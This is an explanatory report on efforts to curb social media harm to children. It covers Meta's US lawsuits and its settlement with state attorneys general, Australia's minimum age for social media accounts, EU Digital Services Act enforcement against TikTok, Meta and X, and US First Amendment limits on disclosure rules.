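This is about as close as a court can come to charging a company for an externality, because the bill covers costs that fell on the whole state. Meta said it would appeal both rulings. A later $25 billion judgment for New Mexico came from a separate case about deceiving Facebook users over privacy, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

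### The settlement that depends on rivals

The largest case opened in Oakland on 18 August, before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. Twenty-nine states had sued, and four of them went to trial first. *Meta faces 29 states in the biggest youth social media trial yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the sum at stake at $1.4 trillion. The states' lawyer told jurors that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry.

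Eight days later Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, which made its terms a court order.

For users under 18, Meta must set default limits that only a parent can lift. It must also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that is not personalised. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes two versions of the main limits:

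| | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily limit** | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| **Night-time block** | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| **Total paid to the states over ten years** | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

The second column takes effect only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make a matching payment, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also lists Snap among the rivals.

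In the terms of the two-firm example, Meta has agreed to be careful first and has offered the states about $5 billion to get its rivals to do the same. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's massive settlement with state attorneys general* points out that matching rules would reduce the disadvantage of being the only major platform with such limits. Meta's willingness to pay extra and accept shorter hours suggests that the disadvantage is real. But the clause would also cost its rivals billions, which Meta might want regardless of any benefit to teenagers.

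In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has already used a version of this arrangement. In September it settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. Keller considers TikTok's promises much weaker than Meta's. Other states that accept them may collect TikTok's money without triggering Meta's stricter limits.

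Florida rejected Meta's deal as "peanuts" and is still suing, as are individuals and school districts. Texas made its own deal with Meta for about $1 billion.

### Are the sums large enough?

Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches 17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. That is about $380,000 a minute. Even if Meta had to pay all of Kaley's $6 million, it would take in that much in 16 minutes. New Mexico's two awards for harm to children total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. Investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

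But 3,824 other cases were pending on 1 October, according to *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit October 2026* (Levine, 2026), a page on a site that carries advertising for lawyers. If every case ended in the same award as Kaley's, the total would be $22.9 billion, or 38% of Meta's annual profit, though other companies would pay part of it. If a quarter of the plaintiffs won that amount, the total would be $5.7 billion.

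Whether this outweighs the gain depends on how much money the disputed features bring in, which Meta does not report. The table covers three guesses at that amount, with all the extra revenue counted as profit.

| Share of Meta's revenue due to the features | Gain per year | $6 million awards needed each year to cancel it | Years of gain that 3,824 awards would cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.2 billion | 34 | 114 |
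| 1% | $2 billion | 335 | 11 |
| 5% | $10 billion | 1,675 | 2.3 |

At 1%, plaintiffs would have to win nearly one such award every day. Individual plaintiffs won one in the first ten months of 2026.

A smaller penalty than this comparison suggests might persuade Meta, because it could switch the features off for teenagers alone and keep what it earns from adults. But the pending cases are about past harm, and Meta would owe any damages whether or not it changes the feed now. Only the prospect of new claims, from children who use the apps in the future, gives it a reason to change.

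The financial terms of the settlement with the states are also weak. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. California, with about 39 million people, will get $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or roughly $38 to $54 per resident. New Mexico's awards are worth about $450 per resident. Awards at New Mexico's rate for the whole country would total around $150 billion, or two and a half years of Meta's profit.

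Meta probably settled because of how much it could have lost in Oakland. The $1.4 trillion at stake equaled seven years of its revenue, so avoiding even a small chance of losing a tenth of that sum would have been worth a lot. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". Steyer also thinks that pending legislation in California and the evidence emerging at trial played a part. In return for settling, the states got a court-backed minimum standard that applies only to Meta.

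### What the companies have changed

Snap removed its Speed Filter in June 2021, a few weeks after the *Lemmon* ruling. It said that few people used the filter. If that is true, Snap lost little by removing it.

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, about a year after the states sued and well before any verdict. These accounts are private by default and mute notifications from 10pm to 7am. Given the timing, the lawsuits may have prompted Meta to introduce them, but Congress was also debating child safety bills at the time, and Meta presents its tools for teenagers as its own initiative.

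Litigation produced the changes in the August settlement, but they are less new than they look. The night-time mute covers exactly the hours that Teen Accounts already covered. EPIC, a privacy group, says that much of the settlement requires Meta to keep commitments it had already made. The settlement still has some value, because a company can quietly drop a voluntary feature when a rival gains on it, but Meta needs a judge's permission to drop a feature the settlement requires.

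Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal does not address infinite scroll, the most disputed feature. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see whether the limits work. Meta has six months from late August to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). It is therefore too early to measure any effect on teenagers, or to see whether they move to TikTok when their two hours run out.

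### Did the apps cause the harm?

Meta's main defence is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". At Kaley's trial, Meta's lawyers pointed to her difficult home life and to problems that began before she used Instagram. Under California law, however, a company can be liable for harm that also had other causes if its negligence was a substantial factor, and the jury found that Meta's negligence was.

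The science is less settled. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that the studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Most of the studies find correlations, which may arise because unhappy teenagers use social media more.

Better-designed studies do find some harm. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared students at American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Where Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on the paper's index, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But the study covered only college students, and Facebook then had no autoplaying video or smartphone alerts. This suggests that a social network can do harm without the features now in dispute,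 which helps plaintiffs show that platforms are dangerous but makes it harder for them to blame the design.

In 2020, Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a brief plaintiffs filed in the federal litigation. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of shelving the research because it disliked the results. Meta says the method was flawed, since people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. The criticism is fair, because participants knew whether they had quit, but it is also a reason to run a better study. Meta is unusually well placed to do that, because it could turn off autoplay or endless scroll for randomly chosen teenagers and compare them with other teenagers.

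An experiment like that would help show whether the feature or the posts caused the harm. Plaintiffs in the design cases most need to prove that the feature did, because Section 230 still protects the company if the posts are to blame. Existing research mostly compares using an app with not using it, so it can't separate the effects of the feature from those of the posts.

### Choice and free speech

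The companies also argue that people choose to use their apps and that parents can supervise their children. Plaintiffs reply that a nine-year-old's choice should not count for much, and that designing a product to be hard to put down makes its use less voluntary for older users too. There is evidence from adults for the second point. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, uses an experiment that gave people ways to limit their phone use, and estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

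If Lanier described Meta's Project Myst accurately, it weakens the defence's argument about parents. It also casts doubt on the settlement, which leaves parents to decide whether the time limits stay on. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should make safe products from the start and not rely on "parents policing their kids".

The free speech defence could do more damage to these lawsuits on appeal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment can protect choosing and arranging other people's posts as a form of expression. But it did not decide whether that protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave, without applying any content standards. Judges have since relied on that open question to let the District of Columbia's case against Meta and New York's case against TikTok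 proceed. A feed that shows whatever keeps a person watching looks a lot like this kind of algorithm, though a company can reply that it also demotes some posts and removes others under its own rules.

Section 230 is probably the bigger threat to Kaley's verdict. Gonzalez Rogers has already held that it covers endless feeds. If California's appeal courts agree with her, they will reject a central part of the theory that won in Los Angeles.

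Settlements leave these questions undecided, which worries some critics. Meta accepted default time limits and night-time blocks, although Gonzalez Rogers had said plaintiffs could not sue over the lack of similar measures. An article in Lawfare calls the deal jawboning, meaning government pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government could not restrict directly. Keller also thinks the settlements get around the First Amendment and give the public, including children, no real chance to object. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues instead that by asking a court to approve the limits, Meta conceded that law enforcers can regulate its design. No court has properly tested either argument, because both parties to the settlement wanted the judge to approve it.

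### Bills to change Section 230

Congress could settle much of this by rewriting the law. The bluntest proposal, the Sunset Section 230 Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced in December 2025, would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Its sponsors hope the deadline would force the industry to negotiate a replacement. If the repeal took effect, plaintiffs could sue over posts as well as design. Companies would have a strong reason to make their feeds safer, but also to delete any post that might lead to a lawsuit, including many that are lawful and useful.

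The Algorithm Accountability Act, from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, is narrower. It would give large social media platforms a duty of care over their recommendation algorithms, and remove Section 230 protection when a company's failure to meet that duty leads to foreseeable injury or death. The duty would apply to all large platforms at once, whereas Meta's settlement, for now, leaves Meta bearing costs that its rivals escape. The bill would not directly help plaintiffs who complain about autoplay or notifications, and families would still have to prove causation.

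Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Even full repeal would leave the companies with their First Amendment defence, which Congress cannot remove by statute.

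## Australia's minimum age for social media accounts

Meta's settlement with the American states put limits on one company that its rivals could avoid, whereas Australia restricted Meta and its rivals together. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, so in principle a platform that complies does not lose its young users to a competitor. Surveys from the first half of 2026 show that most under-16s still use social media. The government is preparing to sue over five services, and the country's highest court is considering whether the law is constitutional.

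### What the Act requires

Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* covers services that have online social interaction as a significant purpose and let users connect with one another and post material. The communications minister can add or exempt services after taking advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator. The ten platforms covered are Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick.

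Each covered platform must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, including accounts opened before the law took effect. The Act does not define the phrase. eSafety's guidelines on it do not have the force of legislation, and platforms choose their own methods. Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024) notes that they would probably need some form of age assurance, the general term for checking or estimating a user's age. Compliance depends on the steps a platform takes, so a platform can comply even if some children get through, and closing a million accounts does not guarantee compliance. The duty covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old can still lawfully watch YouTube without logging in.

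A platform may accept a government identity document as proof of age only if it also offers a reasonable alternative. It must destroy the information it collects for an age check after using it. Breaking the identity document rule carries the same maximum fine as failing to keep children out. The Act set that fine at 30,000 penalty units, which came to A$49.5 million, or about US$34.5 million.

Children and their parents face no penalty. The Australian Government's *Social media minimum age and age assurance trial fact sheet* describes the aim as protecting young people, "not punishing or isolating them". There is also a practical case for exempting them, since a platform can change its sign-up process for every user at once, while a fine would punish a child who may be online mainly because all their friends are.

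### Would users rather everyone quit?

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on that last possibility. Economists usually value a free app by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. The answer therefore combines how much the person enjoys the app with how much they would dislike being the only one without it.

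An experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues gave American college students choices, with real money at stake, about quitting TikTok and Instagram either alone or together with everyone else. On average, students wanted payment to quit alone, which by the usual measure means that the apps benefit them. But they would have paid to have everyone quit, themselves included. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

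Invented figures show how both answers can be sincere. Suppose that, compared with a world without the app, a student is $10 worse off if she and her friends use it and $60 worse off if only her friends do. She would need to be paid $50 to quit alone, but would pay up to $10 for everyone to stop.

This has the same structure as the race between firms, but here the users are trapped. It supports a rule that applies to everyone, because no individual can get the better outcome by deleting an app, and a parent who forbids the app leaves one child at minus $60. It also counters the argument that people who keep using a product must be better off with it.

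The experiment provides only limited support for Australia's law. Its participants were college students, who may feel differently from 13-year-olds, and it measured what they would pay, not their mental health. An average can also hide large losses for some people. The experiment compared a world with the platform to one without it, whereas an age limit leaves the platform running for everyone aged 16 and over, including a 15-year-old's older friends.

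Partial compliance matters even more. Suppose the student's loss from being left out shrinks in proportion to the number of friends who leave. If the law closes her account, she is better off than before only if more than five-sixths of her friends leave too. If only a few leave, her loss grows from $10 to nearly $60.

### How many children left?

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The total had reached 5 million by the following July, more than one account for every six people in the country.

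The number of children who left is much smaller. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the first results:

| Share of under-16s who | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Had a social media account** | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| **Used social media, with or without an account** | 85.9% | 81.5% |

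The number of account holders therefore fell by about a fifth, and the number of users by about a twentieth. Most children who had accounts before the law had kept them or opened new ones. The number of closed accounts is much higher than the fall in account holders, probably because many children had several accounts and had stopped using some of them. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant falls in account ownership on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

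An independent study in the *British Medical Journal* found similar results. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. The law does not apply to the oldest group, so they provide a rough comparison. If use would otherwise have risen among younger teenagers too, the law had slightly more effect than the raw figures suggest, but the sample is too small to be sure.

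Both sets of figures come from the first few months. Later evidence is less complete and no more encouraging. A survey published in June by the research company Pureprofile found that 78% of under-16s still had access. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports August data showing that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point.

There is so far little evidence beyond anecdotes about the law's effect on wellbeing. Some teachers told eSafety that students seemed relieved to be off social media, according to EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects*. eSafety's study will continue for more than a year, and an independent review of the law must begin before December 2027. A finding of no effect would be hard to interpret if four in five children never stopped using the platforms.

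### Getting past the age checks

Evading the law takes little skill. About two-thirds of the adolescents in the *British Medical Journal* study had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or submit a photo. Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account, between 9% and 29% someone else's account, and up to 11% a private browser mode. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that only 31% of children in the Pureprofile survey had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16.

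Some of this was within the platforms' control. JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026) lists practices that eSafety criticised in March, such as letting children repeat the same age check until they passed and doing too little to stop under-16s from opening new accounts.

Platforms can still race to the bottom on age checks. They all have the same duty, but each decides how hard its check is to fool, and children will gather on the platforms where it is easiest. Meta (2026) says it had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June, and complains that platforms are not removing teenagers consistently. It wants a single age check in the phone's operating system or app store. That would remove the advantage of a lax check, but it would also make Apple and Google responsible for checking ages. Weak checks don't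 prove that competition is the cause, since a platform with no competitors would also want to keep its teenagers.

Children can also move to services the law doesn't cover. Pureprofile found that some had switched to Discord and YouTube Kids. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, but that there was no significant change in their use of AI chatbots. Displacement seems to be a smaller problem than evasion for now, perhaps because children who can stay on TikTok have little reason to leave. If better enforcement pushed more children to other services, the minister could extend the law to those services.

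### Fines that have yet to arrive

The original maximum fine of US$34.5 million is about an hour and a half of Meta's worldwide revenue. Spread over 750,000 accounts, it comes to $46 each. If Meta thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost would be under $12 an account. A teenager who stays for years could easily be worth more than that in advertising.

Regulators have also been slow. eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March and planned to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the eSafety commissioner was preparing to take all five to the Federal Court, but as of 20 October the commissioner had not filed a case. The platforms say they are complying.

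In June the government proposed to double the maximum fine and give the commissioner stronger powers to gather evidence. Critics said the original law had not had enough time to work, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, said the new powers would allow "regulatory fishing expeditions". The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July, and a Senate committee backed it in August. Wells said in October that the commissioner now had more powers. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the new maximum fine at A$109.2 million. But Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) gave it as A$49.5 million in November, so the current maximum is uncertain.

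Even the doubled fine would be less than four hours of Meta's revenue. A second law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, could matter more. Parliament passed it on 25 November, and it requires online services to reduce foreseeable harms before they occur and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026). For Meta that would be about $10 billion, nearly 300 times the original maximum under the age law. The new duty also covers games and AI chatbots. It is unclear whether the larger fines apply to the minimum age itself. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the new Act if his party wins the 2028 election.

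### Privacy, isolation and political speech

Many critics of the minimum age accept that social media can harm children. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) divides their objections into two groups, one about what young people would lose and the other about the side effects of checking ages.

To find users under 16, a platform has to assess adults too. It may scan their faces or, as Meta does, use AI to search posts and captions for clues such as a birthday party or a school grade. The government tried to protect users' privacy through the Act's limits on identity documents and its rule on destroying data. These measures reduce the damage from a leak, but the limits also rule out the simplest strict check, which is to require identity documents from everyone, so they probably make the law less effective.

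Teenagers may also lose friends, news and practice at looking after themselves online. Renee Jones, whose son Noah was at first a plaintiff in one of the court challenges, said that the law would leave young people ignorant of the dangers. Before the law passed, some experts urged the government to try other measures, according to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* (2024). The collective trap is a partial answer, because a teenager is less isolated if friends leave at the same time. But that depends on the friends leaving, and it does little for teenagers who met their friends online.

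Two challengers say the law deprives young people of the freedom of political communication implied by Australia's constitution. One is the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney. The other is Reddit, which calls the law "ill-targeted" and says its platform does not belong on the list of those covered, as ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) and Associated Press report.

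The High Court heard both cases on 3 and 4 November. Government lawyers named seven risks from the platforms' design, including addictive use, lost sleep and depression, and called the burden on political communication "indirect in nature and modest in extent". The seven judges must weigh that burden against the harm the law is meant to prevent, and their ruling is probably months away. The law's poor results could help either side, because if most teenagers are still online, it has hardly limited their speech, but it is also harder to show that it protects them.

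The government admits that the law has worked less well than it hoped. It compares the minimum age to drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)), which teenagers also break. This is a reasonable defence of imperfect enforcement, but it is less persuasive about the trap, because a teenager who doesn't drink can still talk to friends for the rest of the week.

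By June 2026, without waiting for the evidence, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had moved towards similar laws, and Portugal, Austria and Denmark had announced plans. Wells is trying to build an alliance of countries to press the largest technology companies on child safety.

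## Disclosure rules for social media platforms in the EU and the United States

Australia's minimum age law sets the same rule for every covered platform, while the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) relies more on disclosure. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their own products each year, publish their findings and reduce those risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has fined three companies under the Act and accused TikTok and Meta of addictive design, but as of early December 2026 it had not made a final decision in either design case. American states that passed similar laws have lost the most ambitious parts in court, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak.

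### How publishing a risk could change a product

Disclosure works only if somebody acts on it, and for a social media platform that could be users, advertisers, researchers or regulators.

Suppose a platform had to report that a tenth of its 14-year-old users watch videos after midnight. A parent would need comparable figures from other platforms to know whether this is unusual. Even with those figures, it would be hard for the parent to act, because a child who leaves the platform alone loses touch with friends. Advertisers fund the platform, but longer viewing gives them more chances to sell. Pressure to reduce this kind of harm therefore has to come mostly from regulators, helped by researchers.

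Advertisers react when their brands appear next to hateful posts. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform, and blamed it for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. If X's account of its losses is right, published research can cost a platform substantial advertising revenue, but such lawsuits also make other researchers hesitate to publish.

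Disclosure rules are also weak because companies write their own reports. A platform that admits its autoplay keeps children awake gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence against it, while a rival that admits nothing looks safer. Companies can therefore race to the bottom on candour unless someone checks their reports.

### The yearly cycle under the DSA

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population, about 45 million people, uses each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, the last of them as a search engine. Each year these companies go through the following steps:

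1. The company assesses the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of its service, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, such as changing its recommendation algorithm.
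3. It hires an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the Act.
4. It publishes the assessment, the measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, and may remove confidential material.

The EU also requires the largest platforms to let outside researchers study public data on their services. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data.

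If the Commission finds a breach, it can order changes and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, much like a settlement.

Companies completed their first assessments in 2023, but the public did not see them until late 2024, by which time the products had changed.

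### What the companies and their auditors wrote

Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first round of assessments and audits mostly neglected the role of design. Companies also gave too little detail about the data and methods they used to judge risks and check whether their measures worked.

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the advocacy organisations Liberties and EPD, scored the second round on elections and public debate and found no substantial progress. Platforms still blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments spreading disinformation, and said little about how their own ranking systems spread it. They listed many safety measures but gave no baseline figures or measured results. Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users. Meta also got the lowest possible score for how well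 outsiders could assess its measures.

These are advocates' judgments, but readers can easily check that the numbers are missing. If a company says it introduced a screen-time reminder but not how many people dismissed it, outsiders can't tell whether the reminder had any effect.

The auditors could have asked for those numbers, and *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains why most did not. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook, agreed in its contract not to give legal interpretations. It often tested Meta against Meta's own definitions, under which "timely" handling of a complaint means within 72 hours. Ernst & Young and KPMG, TikTok's auditor, also declined to reach conclusions on the risk duties that the Commission was investigating, where an independent view would have been most useful. The large accounting firms gave no opinion on the design or operation of the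 platforms' algorithms.

X hired a different firm, FTI Consulting, which did examine the duties under investigation and found no evidence that X had assessed its risks robustly. Holznagel acknowledges that X may have been less compliant than the others. But a platform chooses and pays its auditor, so an accounting firm that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient.

The 2026 reports, which companies began publishing late in the year, improved in some ways. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child safety practices with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat's report now includes the risks of under-13s using the app and of criminals recruiting children. Specific guidance seems to have made the reports easier to compare. But Pornhub again refused to check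 ages across its whole site, and FTI Consulting rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

National regulators could give more guidance through the European Board for Digital Services, which publishes a yearly overview of risks and remedies. In its first overview, the Board declined to judge whether any company's measures were adequate. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the overview for being largely descriptive and not clearly linking particular claims to their sources.

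### X's fine and the design cases

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the fine covered three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The last two concern what outsiders can see, so the Commission was enforcing rules that allow outside scrutiny before it had ruled on any harm from X's feed.

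X has since promised to improve the archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. The Board considered the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026, with some clarifications, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and must then submit an audit.

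X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US government applied to join the case on their side, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The US government objects to the Commission treating Musk and his other companies as part of the business responsible for X. The ruling could affect whose turnover counts when the Commission sets a fine.

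The cases about product design are at an earlier stage. The Commission has issued preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides.

| Company | Alleged failure | Preliminary findings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | Addictive design | 6 February |
| **Meta** | Keeping out under-13s | 29 April |
| **Meta** | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | 10 July |
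| **TikTok** | Protection of minors | July |
| **TikTok** | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | 6 November |
| **Meta** | Scam advertisements | 3 December |

The addictive design findings start from the companies' own risk assessments. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and its time limits are too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and change its recommendations. It makes similar demands of Meta, including turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). These demands go further than Meta's American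 settlement, which does not restrict infinite scroll.

Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that in November the Commission also asked TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok calls those findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

The companies have a serious legal argument that the DSA did not make clear what it required of them. A government may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to foresee what it required. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan points out that the DSA does not mention autoplay or infinite scroll, or define addictive design. Morgan thinks the Commission should have issued guidelines on addictive design first, and suspects the Commission is using preliminary findings to bargain for voluntary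 changes.

This objection is stronger against the remedies than against the complaint about the assessments. A company told to assess harm to children's wellbeing could have foreseen that it should consider their use of its app at two in the morning, but it is much less obvious that the same wording required it to switch off autoplay.

Slow enforcement also benefits the companies. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta's design in May 2024 and took 26 months to reach preliminary findings. In X's case, the final decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, and the same interval would put Meta's decision in December 2027. If the disputed features bring in 1% of Meta's revenue and a quarter of that comes from Europe, Meta would earn about $1.8 billion from them there between the start of the investigation and the decision, at its 2025 revenue. Even a one-in-six chance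 of paying the maximum fine, about $12 billion, would outweigh that gain, but a fine the size of X's, about $137 million, would not.

The Commission has so far fined three companies a total of €870 million under the Act, and 86% of that came from two Chinese marketplaces, AliExpress and Temu (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). The third, X, is the only social media company fined. On 4 December the Commission began asking for evidence on how well the Act has worked.

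### What has changed in the apps

In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching and liking videos. It had not assessed the risks beforehand, and the Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it within days. In August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU, which closed the case, as Cullen International (2024) reports. The scheme was new and easy to give up, unlike the endless feed, which is the core of TikTok's business.

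Meta has made binding commitments to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge its moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Platforms also began offering feeds without personal profiling in 2023, because the DSA directly requires that option. Facebook and Instagram did not save the choice, so users had to make it repeatedly. Holznagel notes that campaigners had complained about this, but the auditor did not mention it as a problem. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to keep users' choice in place, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued.

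In each of these cases, a regulator, a court or a specific product rule forced the change, rather than users or advertisers who had read a risk report. Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk in its first four annual assessments, but the risk stayed largely unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The reports did not solve the problem, but they helped the Commission argue that Meta had known about it.

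### When American companies can refuse to speak

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court held that schools could not make children salute the flag. Companies also have speech rights. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech based on its content. Under this test, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually fails.

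But thousands of ordinary rules also compel speech, including those that require food labels and the disclosure of loan terms. The Supreme Court allowed such rules in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Under the test that grew out of the case, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

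Courts have since disagreed about how far this lenient test extends. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded abortions, because the notice did not concern the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal radio-frequency exposure guidelines. The same court blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks, because the warnings were too large.

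A social media company's risk report is a harder case than any of these, because its product consists largely of other people's speech.

### California's two defeats

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large platforms to send the state's attorney general a report twice a year. In each report, a platform had to say whether and how it defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, describe its policies on them, and give the number of posts it had flagged in each category. It also had to publish its terms of service. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $15,000 a day.

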